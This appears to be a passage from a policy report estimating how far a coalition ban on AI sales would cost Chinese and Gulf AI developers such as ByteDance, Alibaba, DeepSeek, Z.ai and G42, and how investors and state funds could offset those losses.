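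Smaller programmes are funded in the same way. Baidu pays for its Ernie models largely from search advertising, Meituan uses money from food delivery, and Xiaomi sells phones, appliances and cars. These programmes are serious. *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) reports Meituan's claim that it trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on Chinese chips. In mid-July, models from Xiaomi and Tencent were among the most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent access to many companies' models. Such rankings count the text that models process, however, and at Chinese prices even heavy use brings in little money.

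### What a ban on AI sales would cost Alibaba

The formula for direct loss uses the research budget. A technology group's capital spending is easier to find, but it is a less accurate measure of research spending because it leaves out researchers' salaries and, in Alibaba's case, includes data centres built for cloud customers.

BOFIT reports that Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, up from 86 billion the year before. Replacing the two oldest quarters with the two latest gives about 174 billion yuan, or $26 billion, for the year to September.

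Rhodium's estimate of Alibaba's AI revenue, as reported by China Money Network, is $2.4 billion a year. The coalition's part of it is unknown, so suppose it is a quarter, with no replacement and a gross margin of 25%, about what Z.ai earns on API access. Then

direct loss = $2.4bn × 25% × 25% / $26bn ≈ 0.6% of capital spending.

The upper bound is 2.3%. If all of Alibaba's AI customers were in the coalition, the loss would be 2.3% and the upper bound about 9%.

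A quarter may well be too high. Alibaba probably earns little or nothing from Airbnb's use of its Qwen model for customer service. Airbnb told Fortune that the Chinese models it uses are all open-source and run through approved American providers.

Alibaba's own figure for AI-related products, 17.9 billion yuan in the September quarter, is broader than Rhodium's and appears to include computing power rented to other companies for their AI work. If 25% of that amount came from the coalition, the loss would be about 2% of Alibaba's capital spending that quarter, and at most 9%.

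Alibaba, like the specialist labs, could use some of the chips that had served lost customers for research, and it could also build fewer data centres.

The result is similar for ByteDance. If half of its $4 billion of AI revenue came from the coalition and it could save none of the costs of serving those customers, a ban would cut its annual profit of about $40 billion by $2 billion.

### Shutting out the whole company

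A coalition could go further and bar any company that runs a frontier AI programme from selling anything in its members' markets. The line between this and a ban on AI is unclear, because a ban on AI could also cover many of these companies' other products. If read broadly, Trager and colleagues' ban on goods with uncertified AI in their supply chains could apply to a video app whose algorithm chooses what people watch, or a shopping site with an AI assistant.

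ByteDance would have by far the most to lose. More than 30% of its revenue came from abroad in the first half of 2026, mainly from TikTok. That was at least $36 billion in six months, or $72 billion at a yearly rate, which is 18 times its worldwide AI revenue. The overseas share of revenue was about 25% in 2024 and 30% in 2025. Overseas revenue reached about $60 billion in 2025, according to 虎嗅网's *字节，已经是最大的互联网公司* (2026), and accounted for nearly half of the company's growth in dollars that year.

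If half of this money comes from inside the coalition, a company-wide ban would remove $36 billion of yearly sales. At ByteDance's average net margin, it would lose $6 billion of profit, or 15% of its total profit. If ByteDance could cut no costs, it would lose the full $36 billion, nearly all of its current profit. The actual loss should be well below $36 billion because TikTok could close warehouses and rent fewer servers, but it would still pay for engineers and software that also serve other markets.

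A loss on this scale might slow ByteDance's AI work considerably, but the company could still afford to continue it. Its Chinese businesses take in more than $160 billion a year, enough to pay for a frontier programme if its owners accepted lower profits. They might not accept them if they could save TikTok by closing an AI business that still earns so little. The strongest argument for company-wide exclusion is that it gives powerful people inside the company a reason to want the programme stopped.

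Alibaba has less at stake than its foreign revenue suggests. In the June quarter, international retail brought in 27.8 billion yuan, about 10% of group revenue, and global wholesale brought in another 13.9 billion, some of which may come from trade inside China. Together they brought in more than twelve times as much as the AI labs and apps. But *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026) reports that Alibaba's international shops as a whole were still losing money in the September quarter, although the losses were shrinking. Closing them in coalition countries might therefore improve Alibaba's profits once it had paid off leases and staff.

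Alibaba's wholesale business is a more sensitive target. It connects suppliers, many of them Chinese exporters, with business buyers around the world, and 100,000 companies now pay for Accio, its AI tool for finding products and suppliers. A ban would hurt those exporters as well as Alibaba, and a government may listen to many small manufacturers more readily than to one large internet company.

Tencent's foreign business is mostly games. International games brought in 18.9 billion yuan in the third quarter, down 9% from a year earlier. At the 64% gross margin of the segment that includes them, losing every foreign player would cost Tencent about 12 billion yuan of gross profit a quarter, equal to a fifth of its operating profit. The coalition's share of those sales is unclear. *腾讯游戏第三季度收入665亿元、国际游戏收入同比下滑9%，管理层称“AI现阶段无法支撑游戏全流程开发”* (张, 2026) cites third-party data that put 79% of a new Monster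 Hunter game's revenue in Japan and 13% in the United States, but this is only one game.

Tencent also owns foreign studios, including Supercell in Finland. A coalition would be more likely to make Tencent sell these studios than to ban their games. Tencent would then lose the studios' income but receive the sale price, which it could spend on data centres unless the coalition froze the money.

The pressure from company-wide exclusion depends on where a company does business. Xiaomi sells many phones in Europe and would suffer, whereas Meituan delivers food mostly in China and has almost no business in the coalition to lose. A government that wanted to keep a frontier programme could move researchers and chips to a company like Meituan, or have ByteDance spin off its AI laboratory under new owners. To close these gaps, the coalition would have to punish companies that build no AI, which would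 turn the measure into general trade sanctions against China.

### The TikTok precedent

The United States has already threatened ByteDance with the loss of a large Western business. In August 2020 President Trump ordered the company to sell TikTok's American operations. That month China added personalized recommendation technology to its list of controlled exports, which gave Beijing a veto over any sale that included TikTok's recommendation algorithm.

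American courts stalled that first attempt. In 2024 Congress passed a law that gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok or lose the app's access to app stores and hosting companies in the United States, where it had about 170 million users. ByteDance challenged the law up to the Supreme Court and lost, but still did not sell. TikTok shut down in the United States the day before the deadline and came back about half a day later, after Trump, who was about to return to office, promised not to enforce the law for the time being. He then extended the deadline repeatedly.

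The deal that closed in January 2026 gave a joint venture led by US and allied investors control of American users' data and of content moderation. ByteDance kept just under 20% of the venture and licenses the algorithm to it, which the venture retrains on American data. ByteDance still runs TikTok's advertising and shopping businesses in the US, and those businesses have since expanded. 虎嗅网 credits the deal with removing an obstacle to TikTok's growth abroad, and 凤凰网科技 reports a new drive to bring established brands into TikTok's American shop.

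So the threat partly worked. ByteDance gave up majority ownership of a business it had refused for years to sell, and a ban on its small AI sales would not have done that. But ByteDance kept the technology and much of the revenue, and the process took more than five years.

TikTok's US shutdown in January 2025 is the best evidence that ByteDance would rather lose a market than hand over its algorithm. The evidence is not very strong, because Trump had already said he wanted to save the app and ByteDance could reasonably expect the ban to be short. The shutdown did not show what ByteDance would have done after a year without American users.

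Beijing's role matters more for an AI halt. Because the algorithm was under export control, ByteDance needed Beijing's approval to settle, however much it wanted to keep its American business. A deal was reportedly close in the spring of 2025 when new American tariffs led China to withhold that approval. The Chinese government left one of its most successful companies at risk for months while it bargained over something else, and eventually agreed to terms that kept the algorithm under Chinese ownership.

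A licence made that compromise possible because both countries could use the same software. A frontier programme probably has no equivalent, since it either continues or stops. ByteDance could wait out the United States because Europe and Japan stayed open to it, but a joint ban by a coalition would close most rich markets at once and give the company much more reason to settle. It would again need Beijing's consent, this time to give up work that Beijing may value far more than a video app's algorithm.

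## Investors and governments that cover the losses

A specialist lab has no shopping or games business to pay for its research, so it depends on outside investors. DeepSeek raised about $23 billion in two rounds in 2026, although its customers pay it no more than about $1 billion a year. Market exclusion could therefore do more harm by frightening investors than by removing customers. Share prices show little sign of such fear so far, and Chinese state funds and state-owned companies could easily replace what the labs now earn in coalition countries.

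### What the labs raised in 2026

| Lab | Source of money | Amount | Date | Valuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z.ai | Hong Kong listing | HK$4.3bn ($0.55bn) | January | $7.4bn |
| Z.ai | Shanghai share issue (planned) | 15bn yuan ($2.2bn) | announced by June | $66bn (September) |
| MiniMax | Hong Kong listing | HK$4.8bn ($0.6bn) | January | – |
| MiniMax | New shares and bonds | HK$16.0bn ($2.0bn) | July | – |
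| Moonshot AI | Private round | over $2bn | May | – |
| Moonshot AI | Hong Kong listing (planned) | $3bn | early 2027 | $50bn |
| DeepSeek | First outside round | 50bn yuan ($7.4bn) | June | $52bn |
| DeepSeek | Second round | about 105.5bn yuan ($15.7bn) | autumn | $92bn |

Reuters reports that MiniMax raised HK$16.04 billion in July, about $2.04 billion. That is 29 times its overseas sales in the first half of the year and about 160 times its gross profit on those sales. The money would pay for almost three and a half years of research at the rate MiniMax was spending in early 2026, although it may have to repay the part that came from bonds.

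Z.ai's listing in January was smaller. Eleven cornerstone investors, who commit to buying shares before an offering opens, took just under HK$3 billion of the HK$4.3 billion, according to Yicai's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. (Zhipu is Z.ai's older name.) Z.ai planned to spend about 70% of the net proceeds on research. It spent 2.1 billion yuan on research in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard (2026), and at that pace the money would last about seven months. Z.ai soon planned to sell another 15 billion yuan of shares on the STAR Market, Shanghai's technology exchange, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026). That would fund about three and a half years of research at the same pace. Most buyers on the STAR Market are Chinese, and a coalition has little leverage over them.

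Moonshot's valuation and sales have both risen quickly. *China’s Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO* (Jiang, 2026) reported on 22 July that the company had closed a funding round at a valuation of $30 billion. By October its valuation was around $50 billion, according to *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion* (Kitson, 2026). *Moonshot AI Eyes IPO as Kimi K3 Drives ARR to $300M* (Curry, 2026) gives an ARR of $200 million in April and $300 million in July, when demand for the new Kimi K3 model was so strong that Moonshot paused new subscriptions. Rhodium's estimate of $1 billion presumably includes some of the sales that followed.

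A luggage maker that had invested indirectly in DeepSeek's first funding round had to disclose the terms to its own shareholders, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). DeepSeek's founder, the hedge fund billionaire Liang Wenfeng, supplied about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan, according to The Decoder. Nearly all the other investors accepted non-voting stakes that they cannot sell for five years. Liang had told them beforehand that he puts basic research and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, ahead of short-term profit. These investors are not counting on next year's API sales, and they could not quickly sell their stakes if a ban alarmed them.

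DeepSeek did not announce the size of its second round. According to company registration records examined in Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), the new investors hold 17.3% of a company worth about 615.5 billion yuan. Their stake is therefore worth about 106 billion yuan, close to the 105.5 billion in earlier press reports. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) reports that the money is for training, computing power and recruitment, and DeepSeek is building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia. Even if all its customers were in the coalition, DeepSeek would lose at most about $450 million of gross profit a year. The second round would cover that loss for 35 years, though DeepSeek will spend the money much sooner on other things.

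Many of the investors are large Chinese companies from other industries. Tencent and funds backed by the battery maker CATL each supplied about 9.6% of the second round. The carmaker Geely, the appliance maker Midea and the phone maker Vivo also took part. They invest out of profits that a ban on AI would not affect. But several sell a great deal in coalition countries (Geely owns most of Volvo Cars), and the coalition could threaten to restrict those sales unless they stopped funding a frontier programme.

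### How a ban could act through investors

The labs' valuations are very high relative to their revenue. China Money Network reported in September that Moonshot was valued at about 50 times its annual recurring revenue and DeepSeek at 163 times, compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. Investors who pay $50 for each dollar of annual revenue must expect that revenue to grow many times over. A ban would remove whatever part of that growth they expected from the coalition, even if the lab has hardly any customers there yet.

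It is hard to tell how much foreign growth investors expect, because it is unclear how large the Chinese market will become. When Z.ai applied to list, it relied on a forecast that the Chinese market for language models would grow from 5.3 billion yuan in 2024 to 101 billion yuan, about $15 billion, in 2030. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek were together worth about $190 billion in September, almost 13 times the forecast for 2030, and they share the market with Alibaba and ByteDance. If the forecast were right, they would need large sales abroad to justify their valuations. But it was almost certainly too low. Seven Chinese developers already had a combined ARR of $10.7 billion by mid-2026, and although some of it came from abroad, the home market was growing much faster than forecast.

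A lower valuation does not directly reduce a lab's research budget. If the company is worth V before it raises an amount M, the new investors receive

share of the company sold = M / (V + M).

Moonshot, valued at $50 billion before new investment, would sell 5.7% of itself to raise $3 billion. If a ban halved that valuation, it would have to sell 10.7%. If DeepSeek's valuation had been halved, it would have sold about 29% of itself instead of 17% to raise the same amount in its second round. The founders, employees with shares and earlier investors would be poorer, but the labs would have just as much money for training.

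The research budget suffers if investors refuse to buy at any reasonable price. Stock markets sometimes stop funding loss-making companies, and a coalition-wide ban could have that effect on this market. Labs that have raised money recently can wait for investors to return. At the end of October 2025, before its listing, Z.ai had 8.9 billion yuan in cash, short-term investments and bank credit. Earlier that year it had been using up 327 million yuan a month, a rate at which it could have continued for 27 months without new investors. A six-month scare would do little, but a three-year one would leave Z.ai and MiniMax dependent on banks or the state.

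Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek's second funding round was in doubt in July after online posts quoted remarks attributed to Liang at a private meeting. According to Chinese media, the remarks were about relying on Nvidia's chips and China's persistent lag behind the United States. Nobody has confirmed that the posts are genuine. Three months later, DeepSeek had raised twice its original target.

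### Western investors and existing US rules

Western investors play a small and shrinking part in funding Chinese AI developers. Since January 2025, US rules have barred American investors from buying into private Chinese companies that develop AI models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and have required them to report deals involving many smaller models. Training runs of that size are now ordinary for frontier developers. The leading Chinese labs had therefore lost access to most American venture capital before anyone proposed market exclusion, so a coalition cannot threaten to withdraw it.

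The rules exempt shares that already trade on a stock exchange, so American funds can buy Z.ai and MiniMax in Hong Kong. Z.ai has been on the US government's Entity List since January 2025, but that list restricts exports to a company, not ownership of its shares. A coalition could ban these purchases, and perhaps also forbid its banks to work on the listings. Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and the Chinese bank CICC are working on Moonshot's listing, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

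The same report lists HSG and IDG Capital among Moonshot's backers. HSG was the Chinese arm of the American firm Sequoia Capital until the two separated, and IDG Capital began as the Chinese fund of an American publisher. Both may still manage money for Western clients, but Chinese partners run them, and Moonshot's other important investors are Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. Moonshot has also had to move its legal home from an offshore jurisdiction to mainland China to get approval for its listing, which puts it more firmly under Beijing's control.

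Hong Kong share offerings could probably succeed without American buyers, especially as Gulf state funds might replace them. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that investors ordered 1,159 times the shares available in the part of Z.ai's listing reserved for the Hong Kong public, and 15 times those in the international part. Such figures exaggerate demand, because investors order far more shares than they want when they expect to receive only a fraction. Even so, the offering did not depend on any one group of foreign investors.

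### Share prices on the days of bans and rival launches

Share prices are a poor guide to whether investors expect a ban to do serious harm to Z.ai and MiniMax. If they did, the shares should fall when a ban becomes more likely, but the shares swing so widely, for all sorts of reasons, that a ban that took 5% off a lab's value would not stand out. 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型概念股震荡下挫，智谱、MINIMAX-W均跌超10%* (2026) reports that both fell more than 10% on 26 June 2026 but gives no cause. The same newspaper's *港股大模型概念股走弱 智谱跌超9%* (2026) reports that Z.ai was down 9.3% and MiniMax 5% in early trading on 14 July, also without explanation. The newspaper's headlines record falls of 7% or more in Z.ai on at least six days between mid-March and mid-July.

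On Monday 20 July, the American news site Axios reported that the Trump administration might move to ban leading Chinese models (Zhang, 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*). On Tuesday, when Hong Kong investors could react, Z.ai closed up nearly 37% and MiniMax up more than 15%, while the Hang Seng Tech Index of Hong Kong technology shares gained 1.3%, according to 东方财富网.

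Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 the Thursday before, and Gordon reports that Z.ai's shares then lost 40% in two days. The 37% gain still left them 18% below where they started. 每日经济新闻 described Tuesday morning's rise as a rebound after heavy losses, and chip shares were also rising sharply. The threatened American ban did not stop Z.ai's shares from recovering some of the value they had lost to a rival's better model, but that does not show that investors liked the idea of a ban.

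Comparing the two labs removes some of this noise, since news about Chinese AI in general affects both. MiniMax earns a much larger share of its revenue abroad, so news of a ban should hurt it more, and it did rise about 22 percentage points less than Z.ai that Tuesday. But Z.ai had just fallen exceptionally far and had more to recover. A gap that wide had also opened on 15 June, when no ban on Chinese models was in the news, with Z.ai up 34% in early trading and MiniMax up 2%.

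The June jump came just after the United States restricted exports rather than imports, by putting Anthropic's strongest models under export control. 金融界's *智谱一度飙升48%！海外顶尖模型遭出口管制，AI国产替代逻辑再被引爆* (2026) attributes the rise to the prospect that Chinese companies would have to buy domestic models. Z.ai had also just opened its new GLM-5.2 model to all subscribers of its coding service, so the restriction probably does not explain the whole jump. If a coalition shut out Chinese models and also stopped selling its own to China, the Chinese labs would lose foreign customers but face less foreign competition for Chinese ones.

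News about chips moved share prices in the expected direction. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of tight limits on chip sales to China, resigned on 12 November. The next day investors sold shares in Z.ai and MiniMax heavily because they feared that advanced American chips would become harder to get, according to China Money Network's *China AI Stocks Slide as Nvidia Upheaval Revives US Chip Fears* (2026). Shares in the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon rose and were on course to gain about 22% over the week.

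Shares in two other companies, Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, fell that day for a reason much closer to market exclusion. Both make optical transceivers, which connect servers in data centres, and both earn a substantial part of their revenue in the United States. The US government was reportedly preparing to bar imports of new Chinese transceivers. Investors evidently do mark down a company when it may lose an American market that supplies much of its income. The AI labs are a different case because they rely far more on investors' hopes than on current sales.

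The effects of the following week's events cannot be cleanly separated, because they all came within days of each other. Chan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, describes new American rules against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres in other countries. The News International's *US rules target Chinese AI firms with risk of 30% downturn* (2026) reports a sharp fall in Chinese technology shares, but Nvidia had also suspended some shipments, Alibaba's shareholders were suing the company, and there was a US proposal on what American companies must disclose.

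The behavior of private investors is better evidence. News of Moonshot's $30 billion round came two days after the Axios report, too soon for the report to have affected the price much. But by early September, while the threat of a ban remained, investors were discussing $50 billion. They may have doubted that the ban would happen, and the American market alone is smaller than the coalition's. Still, the threat did not stop Moonshot, one of the labs with the most foreign revenue, from raising money.

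### State funds

If private investors left, the Chinese state would be the obvious replacement, and it is already a large investor. Government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025, according to PitchBook data reported in Fortune (2026). The state also supports AI developers in ways that don't involve taking shares.

| Instrument | Size | Period | Main recipients | Money for model training |
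| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National AI industry fund | 60bn yuan ($8.9bn) | since January 2025 | AI companies, including DeepSeek | possibly a large part |
| Third chip fund | 344bn yuan ($51bn) | 2024–2039 | chip factories and their suppliers | only through the AI fund |
| National venture guidance fund | 100bn yuan ($15bn) of central money; target about 1tn yuan | 20 years from 2025 | young technology companies | very little |
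| City investment | about 2.8bn yuan ($0.4bn) in Z.ai | 2025 | labs that open local offices | most of it |
| Computing vouchers | Shanghai 600m yuan ($89m); Shenzhen up to 500m yuan ($75m) a year | since 2025 | companies that rent computing power | a small part |
| Cheap power | up to half the electricity bill | since 2025 | data centres with Chinese chips | a small part |
| Public contracts | less than 143m yuan ($21m) at Z.ai | first half of 2025 | labs that install systems | gross profit only |
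| Tax relief | a second deduction for research costs | permanent | profitable companies | none yet for most labs |

The national AI industry fund matters most to the labs. It was the only outside investor in DeepSeek's first round to buy shares directly and keep its votes, according to The Decoder. Nobody has published how much it invested. In May, The Next Web's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* named the state chip fund instead. The two are easy to confuse because the third chip fund supplied nearly all of the AI fund's capital, so adding them together would count about 60 billion yuan twice.

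The AI fund could invest about $0.9 billion a year over ten years. It also has to support robotics, data and other parts of the industry, so perhaps half of that might reach companies that train models. But the fund doesn't have to spread its money evenly, and in an emergency it could put several years' worth into one lab.

The rest of the chip fund goes to factories, materials and chipmaking machines. None of it pays for training runs, and it helps labs only once the factories produce good chips in quantity, which may take years. With this spending, the state is responding more to input denial than to market exclusion.

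Despite its size, the venture guidance fund would hardly help a frontier lab. The central government put in 100 billion yuan and hopes to attract about ten times as much from local governments, banks and companies. At least 70% of the money should go to early-stage companies worth no more than 500 million yuan, and no single investment in them may exceed 50 million yuan. DeepSeek, worth over a thousand times that valuation limit, is too large to qualify for this money, though the fund may help produce its successors.

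### City money and the example of Z.ai

China's cities compete for promising companies, and Z.ai benefited from this in 2025. Hangzhou's investment funds led a round of about 1 billion yuan in March. Zhuhai added 500 million yuan and Chengdu 300 million within weeks, and two groups owned by Shanghai's city and district authorities invested another 1 billion in July. These rounds raised about 2.8 billion yuan in five months, although private co-investors may have supplied some of it. That is a third of the roughly 8.4 billion yuan Z.ai raised before it listed, and more than the 2.2 billion yuan it spent on research in 2024. According to CGTN, the cornerstone investors in the listing included Beijing's main state-owned capital.

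Outright grants were tiny by comparison. Chinese companies usually record them as "other income", and Z.ai's other income from all sources was 19.3 million yuan in 2024, less than 1% of its research spending. In the first half of 2025 it was 4.6 million yuan, or 0.3%. Companies can also subtract a grant from the cost it covers, so Z.ai may have received more in grants than these figures show. But cities had invested about 145 times its 2024 other income by buying shares, so counting only subsidies would greatly understate the state's support.

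Investors and cities expect a return on the shares they buy. Until Z.ai listed, its investors held redemption rights, which let them demand their money back under certain conditions. Cities also expect offices, jobs and tax revenue. Money from both is still a good substitute for lost sales, because Z.ai could spend it on research straight away and owes no interest on it.

A city can be a customer as well as an investor. Hangzhou invested in Z.ai in the same year that one of its city investment groups hired the company. The Next Web notes that state-backed investors usually bring access to state-aligned customers along with their capital. However, these contracts pay for little research. Z.ai sold 143 million yuan of installed systems in mainland China in the first half of 2025, to private companies as well as public bodies. At a gross margin of 59%, those sales left about 85 million yuan,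 or 5% of its research spending. State orders would have to be many times larger to replace foreign customers, and Z.ai would have to return to the installation work it has been trying to leave.

### Vouchers, electricity and tax relief

Computing vouchers, through which a city refunds part of what a company spends on renting computers, come closer to paying for training itself. Shenzhen pays up to half of a contract, or 60% for a start-up, but caps the total at 10 million yuan per company, which is less than Z.ai spends on research in a day. Shanghai's 600 million yuan could matter more to MiniMax, which has its headquarters there. If MiniMax received a tenth of that money, it would get about $9 million, compared with the $12.6 million of gross profit it made on all its overseas sales in the first half of 2026. Even a minor city scheme can therefore be significant compared with the direct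 loss from a ban.

Electricity is already cheap in China. Gordon credits heavy state investment in generation and transmission, which also makes it easier to add data centres. Some inland provinces reportedly cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours. At 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, it pays 350 million yuan a year, so a 50% cut saves it 175 million yuan ($26 million). Most of the benefit goes to the technology groups and other owners of large data centres, though DeepSeek may qualify in Inner Mongolia. Part of the subsidy only offsets the extra electricity that Chinese chips need to do the same work as Nvidia's.

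Tax relief favours the technology groups even more. A Chinese company may deduct its research costs from taxable profit twice. A high-technology company pays 15% tax, so the second deduction saves it 15 yuan for every 100 yuan of research. Tencent and Alibaba can use this deduction immediately, but Z.ai made losses and paid no income tax between 2022 and mid-2025, so for now the relief would replace none of its lost sales. Z.ai can carry losses forward for up to ten years, and The Standard cites a J.P. Morgan forecast that it will report an adjusted profit by 2028.

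### State money against coalition revenue

The four specialist labs had a combined ARR of about $4.1 billion in mid-2026, according to China Money Network, or $3.9 billion with the lower estimate for Z.ai. The share of their revenue that comes from the coalition is uncertain, but a quarter to a half is a reasonable range. Z.ai may well be below that range. In the first half of 2025, its foreign sales of installed systems, nearly all in Malaysia and Singapore, made up almost a tenth of its revenue, so the estimate that 32% of its revenue now comes from overseas is probably too high.

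Based on that range, a ban would remove roughly $1–2 billion of sales a year. At a gross margin of 25%, the labs would lose about $0.25–0.5 billion of gross profit a year. The AI fund's $8.9 billion would cover the lost gross profit for at least 17 years, or all the lost sales for four to nine years. The fund has already invested some of the money, but it is only one of several possible sources.

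State-owned companies may be an even easier source of money. China Mobile supplied roughly $1.2 billion of DeepSeek's second round, or about 7.7%. An entity under the state-backed broker Citic Securities supplied the same amount, though the broker may have been investing partly for clients. Together, these two investments in a single round of a single lab come to $2.4 billion, which is more than all four labs together would lose in a year without coalition sales, even at the top of the range and with no savings on servers. China Telecom, another state-owned company, also took part. China Mobile earns a profit of about $20 billion a year and could repeat its investment without much difficulty.

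A ban imposed in 2026 would be cheap for Beijing to offset, but it might not be after several more years of sales growth. If the labs' coalition sales rose tenfold, to $10–20 billion a year, a ban would cost as much in one year as the whole AI fund holds, at least until the labs cut their serving costs. The central government could still pay, but it would need new money and a deliberate decision, and other ministries would compete for the same budget.

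### Whether Beijing would pay

The best evidence that the Chinese government would cover a lab's losses is that it has begun investing in labs even without a ban. The state AI fund took a voting stake in DeepSeek at a valuation above $50 billion, in a round that had plenty of private investors and hardly needed state money. State-owned China Mobile has invested in both Moonshot and DeepSeek. These investments are weaker evidence that the state would rescue a lab, because buying into a successful company is easier to justify than keeping a failing one alive. But a lab that lost its Western customers because of a foreign ban would still have good models and a large home market, and officials could present support for it as resistance to foreign pressure.

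Beijing may even be willing to give up some foreign sales. Curry reports that in July 2026 the Chinese government was considering limits on exports of its leading AI models. A government considering such limits cannot regard foreign revenue as essential. This was only a reported proposal, though, and other statements suggest that Beijing wants its models used abroad. Gordon describes the soft-power benefit that Beijing sees in worldwide use of Chinese AI, and quotes Xi Jinping's promise the same month to "uphold openness and win-win cooperation". Market exclusion would reduce that influence, and state funding for the labs could not make up for the loss.

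The Chinese state does not save every lab. 01.AI and Baichuan were among China's most prominent AI start-ups in 2023. By 2025 01.AI had stopped training very large models and Baichuan had narrowed its work to medicine, and no state fund stepped in to keep them at the frontier. Many local governments are short of money, and their investment funds have to account for losses. MiniMax has the most foreign customers, so after a ban Beijing might well let it shrink while concentrating support on DeepSeek or Z.ai. MiniMax's shareholders would lose heavily, but its researchers could find work at the labs Beijing supported.

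## Developers in the Gulf, Russia and India

A ban on AI sales would take very little money from developers in the Gulf, Russia or India, since few of them sell models in coalition countries. The Gulf developers depend on the coalition mainly for chips, and the United States has used that dependence to change whom they do business with. Russia's developers lost Western suppliers, investors and markets in 2022 but kept building language models with money from banking and advertising at home. India's AI start-ups sell mostly to Indians, although some larger companies in its government programme earn most of their revenue from other work in the United States and Europe.

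None of these countries has its own frontier programme. They matter to a halt because a programme from elsewhere could move there, particularly to the Gulf, which is building very large data centres.

### Who owns the Gulf developers and who buys from them

G42, the main AI company in the United Arab Emirates, develops models and runs data centres. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42's shareholders include Microsoft and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. Two public bodies also train models. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which belongs to the Abu Dhabi government, makes the Falcon models, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) makes the K2 models. Both release most of their models with open weights, so they have few sales to lose if they are excluded from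 a market.

G42 publishes no accounts, but its listed subsidiary Presight does. Presight sells AI systems to governments and reported revenue of 3.03 billion dirhams ($825 million) for 2025 (Presight, 2026). Customers outside the UAE paid 38.5% of it, about $320 million, up from 23% a year earlier. The annual report maps 19 foreign markets, including Kazakhstan, Jordan, Uganda and Malaysia, none of them in the United States or the EU.

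Albania, where Presight is building a nationwide smart city system, may or may not count as part of the coalition, since it is a NATO member but has not yet joined the EU, as it hopes to. Presight does not publish revenue by country. If Albania supplied a third of its foreign revenue and counted as part of the coalition, the coalition would account for 13% of Presight's revenue. Presight's *Review Report and Condensed Consolidated Interim Financial Information* (2026) implies a gross margin of 34% for the first half of 2026, so on that assumption losing Albania would cost Presight roughly $35 million of gross profit a year.

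At home, Presight sells mostly to state bodies, including Abu Dhabi's police and the central bank. EnterpriseAM reports that 27.4% of Presight's revenue in the last quarter of 2025 came from AIQ, its joint venture with the state oil company ADNOC.

HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's national AI company, belongs almost entirely to the state. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, founded it in May 2025 and keeps 51%. Abdel Azim (2026) reports in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* that the state oil company Aramco acquired the rest and will use HUMAIN's services in its own operations. HUMAIN makes an Arabic model called ALLaM and, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026), a chat app and a line of computers. HUMAIN does not publish revenue by market.

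If the Gulf companies come to sell much to the coalition, it will probably be computing power. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of Humain's 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reports that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, also presents AI services as a possible export business. A ban on foreign models might not cover rented servers. If it did, the coalition's own developers would lose data centres they had planned to use.

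### How much state money they receive

Abu Dhabi does not publish how much it gives G42, TII or MBZUAI, but one American supplier's sales indicate the scale. The AI chip maker Cerebras had revenue of $510 million in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO*. MBZUAI accounted for 62% of that and G42 for 24%, according to Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*. MBZUAI, a university, therefore bought about $316 million of equipment and services from Cerebras, nearly as much as Presight earned from all its foreign customers. The possible loss in Albania is about 8% of what MBZUAI and G42 together spent at Cerebras.

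Saudi figures are easier to find. Aramco is paying about $2.6 billion in cash into HUMAIN in 2026, on top of whatever PIF has already spent. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that HUMAIN signed loan agreements in November for up to $667 million with the state's National Infrastructure Fund. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) breaks this down into $293 million for 25 megawatts of chips and $373 million for power connections that could eventually serve a gigawatt.

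The chip loan comes to about $12 million per megawatt. Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, reports that HUMAIN wants 1.9 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030. At that rate, the chips alone would cost about $22 billion, and Aramco's cash would cover about 12% of that. PIF has told its companies to rely on it less, and HUMAIN is preparing to sell shares to the public and raise a $2.5 billion fund for data centres. The Saudi state is therefore a less dependable funder than the Chinese state, but it would have almost no lost model sales to replace.

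### Why chips give the coalition more leverage in the Gulf

This dependence had begun by 2023, when TII trained its largest model, Falcon 180B, on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. Amazon could have stopped the run by closing TII's account. Training the model's 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

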